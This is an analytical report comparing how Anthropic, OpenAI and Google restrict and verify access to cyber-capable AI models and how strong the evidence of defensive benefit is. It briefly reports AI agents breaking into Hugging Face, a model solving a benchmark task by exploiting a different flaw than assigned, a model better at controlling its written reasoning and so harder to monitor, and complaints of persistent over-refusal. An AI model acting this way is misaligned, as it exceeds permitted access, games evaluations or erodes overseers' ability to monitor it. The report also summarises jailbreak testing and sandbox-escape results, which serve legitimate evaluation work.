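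Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which is encouraging but does not show whether Fable now interrupts defenders less often than it did at launch. If blocks had grown two and a half times between June and Fable 5.1, a 60% cut would only return them to their June level. The launch figure does not settle the question because it counts sessions and includes blocks for biology and copying.

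### Who qualifies for fewer restrictions

Legitimate security workers can apply to the Cyber Verification Program to have fewer of their requests blocked. The program began with a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 6, it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
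| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, with delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the evidence each tier requires. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. An organization must also give its registration details.

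Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. An established testing firm can qualify with a recent CVE credit or a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without either can qualify by showing at least a year of registration, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or report. A company's internal team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Organizations also need background checks and company-controlled devices.

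Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and must explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

These requirements cover identity, competence, authorization and security. Applicants do not have to show that they have fixed any flaws or that their work protects people outside their organization. The program is therefore good at excluding likely attackers, but admission is not evidence of a defensive benefit. Anthropic could collect such evidence by asking members to report their fixes when they renew their access.

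The Hacker News reported how the program's access tiers affected Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test with 50 cyber tasks. Defense Access blocked 46 of them. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Users outside the program would have been blocked at the first prompt of every task. The tasks appear to be mostly offensive, so Anthropic may have intended Defense Access to block most of them.

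Separating defensive from offensive access creates a problem for people who maintain open-source software alone. They can apply only for Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real but not developing exploits. The PHP case showed that a repair sometimes becomes urgent only after someone has built a working exploit. A solo maintainer who needs an exploit would have to find an organization with Red Team Access to help, which takes time.

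### The case against choosing a few partners

In April, Anthropic decided almost alone which defenders would get Mythos, the best tool available. Its partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, so early access also gave them an advantage over competitors. Axios reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A company with industry connections is better placed to lobby than a water utility or a volunteer.

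When Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, it acknowledged that the original partners had not represented power, water, healthcare and communications well. Attacks on these industries can endanger lives. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The program's roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them.

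Anthropic's main reply is that its partners' repairs protect far more people than the partners themselves. It chose organizations whose software others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of the June group could affect more than 100 million people. This reply is strong for Linux, browsers and operating systems, but weaker for a partner such as the bank that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

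Anthropic also argued that it had always meant to widen access but could not safely do so faster while its safeguards were unfinished. The patch figures support some caution, because thousands of new users scanning the same open-source projects could have added to the backlog. But that risk does not explain why a hospital supplier should have had to wait to scan its own code.

In August, Anthropic found a way to reach such companies without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that enterprise customers could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code and returns flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't prompt the model directly, so they can't ask it to write an exploit, for example. This answers much of the objection for businesses that can pay. Some risk remains because an intruder could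 still submit stolen code.

In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, while maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws from the open-source scan. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to companies being able to fix their own code without relying on volunteers. It did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, and outsiders can't check them. But if the figure is roughly right, many organizations outside Glasswing could have made themselves safer with a model they already had, and the main shortage was of people to make repairs.

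## OpenAI's cyber-capable models and Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic started with about 50 chosen organizations and widened access over six months, whereas OpenAI became more selective. In February 2026, OpenAI invited anyone who worked in security to apply for looser restrictions, but in November it offered its strongest cyber model to only a small group of customers. As its models improved, OpenAI also changed its explanation of how they would help defenders.

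### From a warning to a product

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gave some of the figures behind the warning. GPT-5 scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into prepared targets, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI was particularly concerned that models could now work alone for longer, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

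Two months later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and Trusted Access for Cyber, and used the same rise in skill as a reason to give defenders access. It argued mainly that access would give defenders a head start, but also that refusals hinder them. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions had long caused friction for people doing good-faith security work, so the program was partly a remedy for a problem that its own safeguards had created. It also acknowledged that its new filters might affect ordinary developers while it adjusted them.

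In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users and planned to admit thousands of people. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained this model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Any extra benefit from the Cyber version therefore had to come from work that GPT-5.5 would have refused.

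OpenAI offered little evidence of GPT-5.5-Cyber's defensive benefit. Its launch post quoted executives at Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk, but none mentioned the model by name, and Intel's representative only looked forward to working with OpenAI. The model also refused more requests than its purpose would suggest. In a test OpenAI published in August, it completed 57.3% of advanced security requests, and researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

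In June, OpenAI shifted its emphasis from finding flaws to fixing them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) conceded that "discovery alone does not protect users" and announced a project in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits would review findings to spare open-source maintainers some of the work. The same day, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber and promised to speed up patching from start to finish.

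The results OpenAI cited were still mostly discoveries of flaws and exploits for them. A list reproduced by The Hacker News (2026) included 34 flaws in the FreeBSD operating system, 10 exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari browser, and 24 exploits that gave an ordinary Linux user greater control of the machine. A few items had CVE numbers, including four in the networking program dnsmasq and one in Firefox, so outsiders could check whether those flaws had fixes.

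### What each tier unlocks

On August 10, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided trusted access into two tiers. Daybreak is OpenAI's overall cyberdefense program.

| Access | What users get | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Default | General models with full safeguards | Ordinary work, including secure code review |
| Daybreak Blue | General models with safeguards adjusted for security work | Finding flaws, analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches |
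| Daybreak Red | Models trained specifically for cybersecurity | Advanced vulnerability research, validating exploits, authorized break-in tests |

Individuals and organizations can apply for either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, restricts what they may use the models for, requires legal attestations and monitors their activity. It also announced that from September 1 individual accounts would need hardware security keys, physical devices that make it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password.

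The rules OpenAI described in May still barred trusted users from stealing credentials, deploying malware, hiding on a compromised machine or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI illustrated the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a program to check whether a website used a vulnerable version. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

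OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tools and tested them on a local copy. The request did not show that the user had permission to attack that address. At this level of access, the rule against attacking other people's systems depends heavily on OpenAI's vetting of users and its ability to spot abuse.

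In August, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Daybreak Red model, with a request for a tool that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Someone with those cookies may be able to enter the owner's accounts without a password. A team hired to test a company's defenses could use the tool legitimately, but a thief could use the same code.

#### The gap between Blue and Red

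OpenAI's test of advanced requests covers tasks such as bypassing logins and building exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that GPT-5.6-Cyber was built on, completed 1.5% of the requests by default and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue therefore still blocks almost all of the work that Daybreak Red allows.

Daybreak Blue already covers most of the steps needed to repair software. OpenAI reported in September that Blue let both Sol and its successor, Astra, complete all the tasks in a test of finding, analyzing and patching flaws. It also raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks on a defender's own systems.

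Anyone who claims that defenders need Red should therefore identify a repair that Blue could not have produced. OpenAI's best evidence in August was a quotation from Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps. He said GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. That is a large improvement, but Atkinson did not say whether the work led to a fix.

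In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at developing exploits on one benchmark but did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the weaker result to shorter, less detailed reports. Maintainers rely on vulnerability reports to reproduce and fix flaws, so the less restricted model may have been the worse choice for some defensive work.

### Many verified defenders or a few chosen partners

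OpenAI argues for broad access on the grounds that organizations of every size run software that attackers can exploit, and a developer that picks a few dozen partners will miss most of them. In August, OpenAI said it wanted to reach "trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers used AI at scale. Verification also lets a small company or an independent researcher get access without the connections that helped some companies reach Anthropic.

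As with Glasswing, the case for wider access is strongest for private code, because more users scanning open-source code may only add to the maintainers' backlog. OpenAI's work with Trail of Bits is a sensible response to that problem, but it depends on a limited supply of human reviewers.

The main objection is that verifying someone's identity reveals little about their intentions, and that the risk grows with the number of accounts. If each approved account has a 0.1% chance per year of being taken over by an attacker, the chance of losing at least one in a year is about 18% with 200 accounts and more than 99% with 5,000. Hardware keys that cut the risk per account by 90% would lower the chance for 5,000 accounts to 39%, still more than double the chance for 200 accounts without keys.

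Monitoring can limit the damage from a stolen account, though an attacker may avoid suspicion by dividing the work. OpenAI lists compromised trusted users among the threats to Astra, along with people who combine harmless-looking steps across several sessions or accounts. The damage also depends on what the account can access, which is a good reason to give many people Blue and only a few Red.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, both from misuse and from the models' own behavior. It argued that "despite these risks", giving defenders access was crucial. This comes close to the offset argument, because OpenAI cited a benefit as its reason for accepting a risk. But it gave no estimate of either, and it planned to publish GPT-5.6-Cyber's system card later. At launch, readers could not check whether that model's safeguards would be enough if the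 benefits were not counted.

OpenAI's later decisions brought its approach closer to Anthropic's. Once its models became dangerous enough, OpenAI too chose a small group to receive access first and promised to expand it. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would initially get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI also offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers before the rest.

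### The delay and release of Astra

On August 7, three days before it expanded Daybreak, OpenAI announced that Astra might qualify as Critical and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

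Astra's possible rating caused only part of the delay, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on August 28. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* objected that no independent party had authority over the decision. OpenAI had written the threshold and decided for itself when it had done enough to continue. Outside testers advised the company but could not stop the release. On September 1, less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later.

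#### The evidence for the Critical rating

In its most realistic tests, OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found new flaws in a widely used browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some standard protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained greater privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

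Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, is less informative because in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw it recalled from training. In response, OpenAI built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also used two previously unknown flaws.

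Outside testing by Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI, was slightly more reassuring. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so the rating may have been somewhat cautious.

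These tests measured Astra's ability to attack, but their findings were also useful to defenders. OpenAI asked Astra to write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and sent the findings to the maintainers. Irregular was also disclosing its discoveries, including a flaw that let anyone read or change data in a widely used cloud database. Any fixes that followed would be benefits of testing Astra, but OpenAI and Irregular could have produced them without releasing the model to anyone.

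#### Whether defensive benefit counted

OpenAI's published list of the seven most important points about the safety of the launch includes no benefit to defenders. The points cover dangerous capabilities, resistance to manipulation, alignment, monitoring and safer behavior. One of them counts against the release: Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it is better at controlling the reasoning it writes down.

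The system card gives a similar account of the formal decision. A confidential report on safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that they were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI's public summary of the report describes three disasters that the safeguards had to guard against:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
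- disruption of power grids, factories or other critical infrastructure
- a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars

OpenAI then presented evidence that attackers would struggle to use Astra for such purposes. Without its outer filters, the model refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's automated searches found new tricks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for both evading its policies and preserving the model's abilities.

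The card discusses defensive benefit in a passage about Daybreak Blue, where OpenAI stated that defenders must find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. OpenAI supported the passage with completion rates for finding flaws, patching them and writing exploits. These rates show that an approved defender can work despite the safeguards, but they don't show how many flaws defenders fixed or whether attacks became rarer.

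With Daybreak Blue, both Astra and Sol completed every task in the test of finding and patching flaws, so the completion rates can't show that Astra was better for ordinary defensive work. A better measure would compare the repairs that similar security teams finished with each model in the same number of weeks. OpenAI could have collected this data from its first testers before giving more defenders access.

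OpenAI stated Astra's defensive benefit and measured whether defenders could use the model, but based its public case for release on safeguards. That makes the case easier to evaluate, because it would be just as strong if Astra helped no defenders. But the full safeguards report is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether defensive value influenced OpenAI's leadership in private.

At launch, OpenAI withheld some of the model's capabilities from defenders. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described a default version that could review code for security but blocked requests to create exploits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the limits would stop some legitimate work. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Programmers could still use Astra to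 write safer code, which may turn out to be its largest defensive benefit, though this benefit would be hard to measure.

### The evidence for GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on November 5, is a version of Astra trained for security work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* emphasized that the model could find exploitable flaws and would stay within the limits researchers set. By this stage, OpenAI was defending access partly on the grounds that the model itself would act as intended. The model's behavior mattered because even a trustworthy customer could cause harm with an agent that attacked the wrong system.

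The launch included stronger evidence of benefit than earlier ones, but the most striking figures measure attack.

| Result | What it shows about attack | What it shows about repair |
|---|---|---|
| 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity | The model can find serious flaws in a well-tested browser | Mozilla had shipped fixes for many of them by launch |
| 30 known Firefox issues more severe than previously reported | The model can find a worse use for a known flaw | Maintainers know which flaws to fix first |
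| 1,724 Linux flaws reproduced | The model can trigger the flaws | Maintainers have something to test a fix against |
| Working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 | The model can turn 55% of them into attacks | The flaws are serious, and the model drafted patches |
| 48.5% on ExploitGym | The model can exploit flaws it is given | Nothing directly |

#### Firefox

The 81 Firefox flaws are the best evidence of a defensive benefit, because Mozilla judged their severity and began fixing them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI supplied evidence and a reproducible test for each flaw. This saves maintainers the time of working out for themselves whether a report is real.

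Readers can check the figure against Mozilla's security advisories. Bot Mutiny relayed a report by the news site Crypto Briefing that Mozilla had credited OpenAI in its advisory for Firefox 159, but Bot Mutiny had not checked the advisory. A credit would confirm that OpenAI contributed, but readers would need to count the entries crediting OpenAI to see how many of the 81 flaws they covered. The count could fall below 81 even if the figure is accurate, because a CVE entry can group several flaws and some fixes may still be in progress.

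In an earlier advisory, published on August 18, Mozilla (2026) credited Amy Burnett of OpenAI with reporting at least two flaws in Firefox's JavaScript code, including one with a high impact. Each entry lists the flaw, the person who reported it and the affected part of the browser. The advisory is good public evidence that OpenAI's staff helped make Firefox 154 safer, but it doesn't mention a model. It also came out 11 weeks before GPT-6 Cyber launched, so it is poor evidence for that model.

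#### Linux

The Linux result came from a single run of an automated system on the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, agents searched the code for possible flaws, and the system then validated them, tested whether an attacker could exploit them and generated patches. All 948 flaws allowed local privilege escalation, in which someone who can already run programs on a machine gains more control over it.

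An attacker therefore needs another way in first, such as a stolen account or a flaw in a web server. The kernel flaws are still dangerous, especially on machines that many customers share. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the exploits gave root access, or full control of the machine, at a cost of about $1,280 per flaw.

A model-generated patch closes no path to root until maintainers accept it and users install it, but OpenAI's title describes the result as a thousand fewer paths to root. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, went further and credited the model with patching the flaws. OpenAI wrote that maintainers were moving quickly. The number of patches merged into Linux, which anyone can check because kernel changes are public, would be much better evidence than the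 number generated.

Fadilpašić also reported that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws, which would be about 316. These discoveries are less novel, but the repairs may be more valuable because attackers can read the same discussions and so are more likely to find these flaws than ones that only a very capable model can uncover.

One strength of the test is that OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the same research system. Sol produced exploits for 166 flaws, so most of the improvement probably came from the model rather than the software around it. But approved Red customers already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber's specialized predecessor, which would be a more useful comparison. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in an operating system kernel it did not name. If that kernel was Linux and the two counts are comparable, GPT-6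 Cyber found a little over twice as many flaws as GPT-5.6-Cyber, compared with nearly six times as many as Sol.

The low cost helps both defenders and attackers. A company could pay for the whole $1.2 million run and give the results to maintainers, but an attacker with a comparable model might need only one exploit. The $1.2 million doesn't include human labor. At two hours per patch, reviewing all 948 patches would take one maintainer nearly 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

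## Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google uses two AI agents, which are programs in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a debugger. Big Sleep looks for unknown software flaws, and CodeMender works out what causes a flaw and writes a patch. Google also makes the Chrome browser, so it can repair some of the affected software itself and send the fix directly to users. Google's results are good evidence that AI can help defenders, but much weaker evidence that everyone should have access to the models inside the agents.

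### How Big Sleep finds flaws

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a 2024 project of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days. Naptime gave a language model the tools human researchers use to search source code, run short scripts and watch a program in a debugger. The model predicted where the code might fail, wrote an input meant to trigger the failure, ran it, and revised the prediction if nothing happened. A crash that others can reproduce is much better evidence than a model's assessment that code looks unsafe.

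In November 2024, Google announced Big Sleep's first discovery, a flaw in SQLite, a small database built into many phone apps and browsers. Researchers had shown the agent recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related mistakes. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release. Google initially called this the first unknown bug that an AI tool had found in real software. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported that Google narrowed the claim to memory-safety bugs, since other AI tools had already found other kinds of bugs.

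In August 2025, Google published a first batch of 20 flaws found by Big Sleep. They affected programs including a multimedia framework, printer filters and the Redis database, and their possible impact ranged from low to high (iTnews, *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*). Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra said the agent found and reproduced each flaw without help, but a human expert checked the findings before Google reported them (Dataconomy, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*, 2025). The count doesn't show how many findings the experts rejected, so outsiders can't use it to calculate a false alarm rate.

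### Checking the SQLite exploit claim

In July 2025, Google said it believed Big Sleep was the first AI agent to directly stop attackers from exploiting a flaw. Google's threat intelligence team had seen signs that someone was preparing to exploit SQLite but could not identify the flaw until Big Sleep found it, Techzine reported.

If the account is right, it is nearly ideal evidence for the hardening argument, because an attacker had apparently already chosen to target the flaw. Outsiders can check part of the account because the flaw has a public identifier, CVE-2025-6965.

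| Part of the claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| The flaw was real | The CVE entry and SQLite's own fix |
| A fix was available | SQLite 3.50.2, released in late June 2025 |
| Big Sleep found the flaw | Google's account |
| Attackers were preparing to use it | Google's account |
| The fix came before any attack | Google's account, which news outlets reported differently |

According to the CVE entry, a query to an older version of SQLite could contain more aggregate terms (calculations such as sums and averages) than available columns, which could corrupt memory. Google issued that entry itself, so SQLite's decision to change its code is more independent confirmation of the flaw. SQLite released the new version more than two weeks before Google's announcement.

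The last row of the table is the hardest to settle. Neowin's *Google's new AI tools are actively hunting and fixing critical cyber vulnerabilities* described attackers as already exploiting the flaw, whereas Techzine described only preparations. If Neowin was right, Big Sleep cut an attack short but did not prevent it. Google could strengthen its claim by publishing dated evidence of the attackers' preparations, once doing so would no longer reveal how it monitors attackers.

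The flaw may also have been less dangerous than the story suggests. An attacker had to get SQLite to run a malicious query, which many applications don't allow outsiders to do. SQLite is also built into other programs, so users weren't safe until the makers of those programs shipped the new version. The fix is grade 7 evidence on the scale used earlier, and the prevented attack would be grade 9, but only Google can currently vouch for the attack.

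Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the vendor, product, report date and 90-day deadline for flaws the team has reported since June 2025. The list shows when a vendor learned of a flaw, but it has no column for whether a person or an AI agent found it.

### The surge in Chrome fixes

Google's largest results come from Chrome. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* reports that Big Sleep found bugs in the browser's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025, and that Google built another Gemini-based system in early 2026 to search the browser for bugs. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to SecurityWeek.

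One discovery was a 13-year-old flaw that could let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10.

This is better evidence of protection than most developers can offer, because Chrome downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it. But Google did not attribute all 1,072 fixes to AI, and the newer system deserves more credit than Big Sleep. Before Google explained its method, outsiders couldn't tell which model was responsible, because the company had access to Anthropic's Mythos, as SecurityWeek noted.

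The flaws AI finds may also be unusually serious. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reported Google's finding that AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. That could be because the models are good at finding such flaws or because researchers ask them to look for the worst ones. Fixing these flaws should prevent more harm than fixing typical ones, but an attacker with a similar model would also find flaws that are more useful to them.

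### How CodeMender writes and checks a patch

CodeMender starts from a known flaw. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, described an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think models that works roughly as follows:

1. It uses a debugger and code search to trace a crash back to its cause.
2. It writes a patch.
3. It tests the patch with program analysis, including fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, and solvers that check logical statements about the code.
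4. A second model compares the old and new code and looks for anything the patch might have broken. If it finds a problem, CodeMender tries again.
5. A human researcher reviews the result before Google sends it to the maintainers.

The first step matters because a program often crashes far from the original mistake. In one of Google's examples, the crash report showed a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements in an XML file. A patch at the site of the crash might have stopped that crash without fixing the mistake.

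CodeMender can also rewrite code to prevent a class of flaws. Google used it to add annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library in which attackers had exploited a buffer overflow to break into iPhones in 2023. With the annotations, the compiler inserts checks that stop the program if it goes outside a block of memory. Google wrote that the 2023 flaw would have been "rendered unexploitable forever". The claim is reasonable for attacks that take over a device, but an attacker might still make the program crash, and the protection applies only to copies of libwebp compiled with the checks turned on.

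The human review matters because AI-written patches can pass tests without fixing the problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked OpenAI and Anthropic models to patch six complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Few patches met this standard. Some blocked only one of several routes, and others added fragile checks that satisfied the tests.

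Mierczuk and colleagues did not test CodeMender, and they chose difficult flaws and sometimes deliberately gave the models wrong information. Their results are therefore weak evidence of CodeMender's overall success rate. But they show why a developer should report how many patches passed expert review, not just how many passed automated tests.

### The 72 fixes and later work

In October 2025, Popa and Flynn of Google announced that CodeMender had "upstreamed" 72 security fixes over six months to open-source projects, including one with 4.5 million lines of code. Programmers normally use "upstreamed" for changes that maintainers have accepted. But Popa and Flynn also wrote that maintainers had accepted "many" of the patches submitted to critical libraries, which implies that others were still waiting or had been rejected.

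The announcement did not list the 72 accepted patches or state how many Google had submitted. If Google had submitted 80, the acceptance rate would be 90%. If it had submitted 200, the rate would be 36%, and maintainers would have reviewed 2.5 times as many patches for the same number of repairs. Popa and Flynn promised technical papers in the following months, where these figures would naturally appear.

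In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, which has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. When OSS-Fuzz crashes a program written in C or C++ and detects a memory-safety flaw, CodeMender receives the crash details, looks for the cause and tries to attach a patch to the report. Kilian and Ingram acknowledged in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that many maintainers had received AI-generated patches that took up more time than they saved. Google checks whether a project accepts AI-written code, tests each patch in isolation and, during the beta, has its own engineers review the patches.

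This design avoids much of the trouble Anthropic had with its open-source scan. A reproducible crash gives the maintainer a real bug to start from, and Google's engineers do some of the reviewing. But it covers fewer kinds of bugs, because fuzzing rarely catches mistakes that don't crash a program, such as a missing permission check. Kilian and Ingram gave no total for patches delivered or accepted, so the 72 fixes from 2025 remain the clearest public figure for CodeMender's open-source repairs.

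Faster patching also makes it more important to install patches quickly, because attackers can work backward from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reported in November that an AI framework had done this without human involvement.

### The agents in Gemini's release documents

The published documents for recent Gemini models give little sign that Google used results from Big Sleep or CodeMender as formal grounds for release. Google assesses its models under its Frontier Safety Framework, which is organized around dangerous capabilities and the measures that limit them. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists cybersecurity as one of four areas of severe risk. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an alert threshold for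 cyber skills but not the critical level above it. A model's record of fixing flaws would not show whether it had reached either level.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its cybersecurity section covers threat models, then capability tests, outside testing and conclusions. None of the headings on cyber risk or misuse safeguards refers to Big Sleep, CodeMender or benefits to defenders. The text may still mention them, but the headings show that Google did not give defensive benefit a separate assessment alongside the risks.

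Defensive use does appear in the report under another heading, where Google lists the Fairwind Program among its safety and security mitigations, much as OpenAI treats trusted access as a safeguard. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page describes background checks and a rule that partners may use the models only for defensive and research purposes. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, which is easier for Google's existing customers than for a volunteer maintainer.

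CodeMender is more prominent in decisions about access. In July 2026, Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners, who would use it through CodeMender. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Popa and Flynn cited the technology's dual-use nature and said the restriction would give defenders a "head start". In September, Flynn described early access as an "adaptation window" for strengthening systems.

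#### A head start of 13 days

The head start was short for Google's next major models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Argon on September 30 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense, and Google opened it to everyone on October 13. Google gave selected cyber defenders access to its successor, Carbon, from October 28. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that Google gave no date for wider access, promising it only "as soon as possible". Carbon's general release came on November 10, 13 days after its launch, as described in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026).

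Thirteen days is very little time to repair software. In the earlier invented example, defenders who complete 20 patches a month would finish about nine in that time. The Moody's figures suggest that organizations would then typically take about three months to install them.

Google's best defense is that the public version of Carbon has safeguards, so attackers did not necessarily get the model's full cyber capabilities on November 10. This defense depends on how strong the safeguards are. With its guardrails off, Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, compared with 48.5% for OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber. The two companies may have run the test differently, but Google gave the public a safeguarded version of a model whose cyber capabilities seem at least comparable to GPT-6 Cyber's.

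Google DeepMind's main page for Gemini 4 supports this reading. Its safety section covers refusals of harmful requests, resistance to hidden instructions, monitoring, and more secure test environments. The page separately mentions the Fairwind Program, which defenders can apply for, and does not mention Big Sleep or CodeMender. Google's public case for releasing the models to everyone therefore relies on safeguards, as OpenAI's did for Astra.

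### From Google's own use to a public release

Google could have fixed every one of those Chrome bugs without releasing Gemini to anyone. Its staff chose the code, paid for the computing, checked the findings and shipped the updates. To justify a public release on defensive grounds, Google would need to show that outsiders used the model to fix bugs that Google would not have fixed for them.

CodeMender's results also depend on tools and reviewers that outside programmers don't get when they ask Gemini alone for a patch. Attackers need less, because they don't have to write a patch, test it for side effects or get a maintainer's approval. A general release of the model may therefore give outsiders more of the agents' offensive value than of their defensive value.

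Google has reduced this imbalance by offering CodeMender as a product. Since July 2026, cloud customers have had access to a preview that runs on publicly available Gemini models. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes how CodeMender scans a customer's code, builds an exploit in a sandbox to confirm each flaw, and proposes a tested fix for the customer's programmers to approve. Salesforce's security chief praised it, and a manager at the brokerage Robinhood said it had found critical flaws that the company's other AI tools had missed. Google chose these testimonials, but they concern private code that Google could not have repaired on its own.

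The product also carries some risk. CodeMender can analyze third-party software, so a dishonest customer could use it to get working exploits for other people's programs. Google promises not to retain customers' source code, which protects honest customers but may leave Google with less to examine if it suspects abuse.

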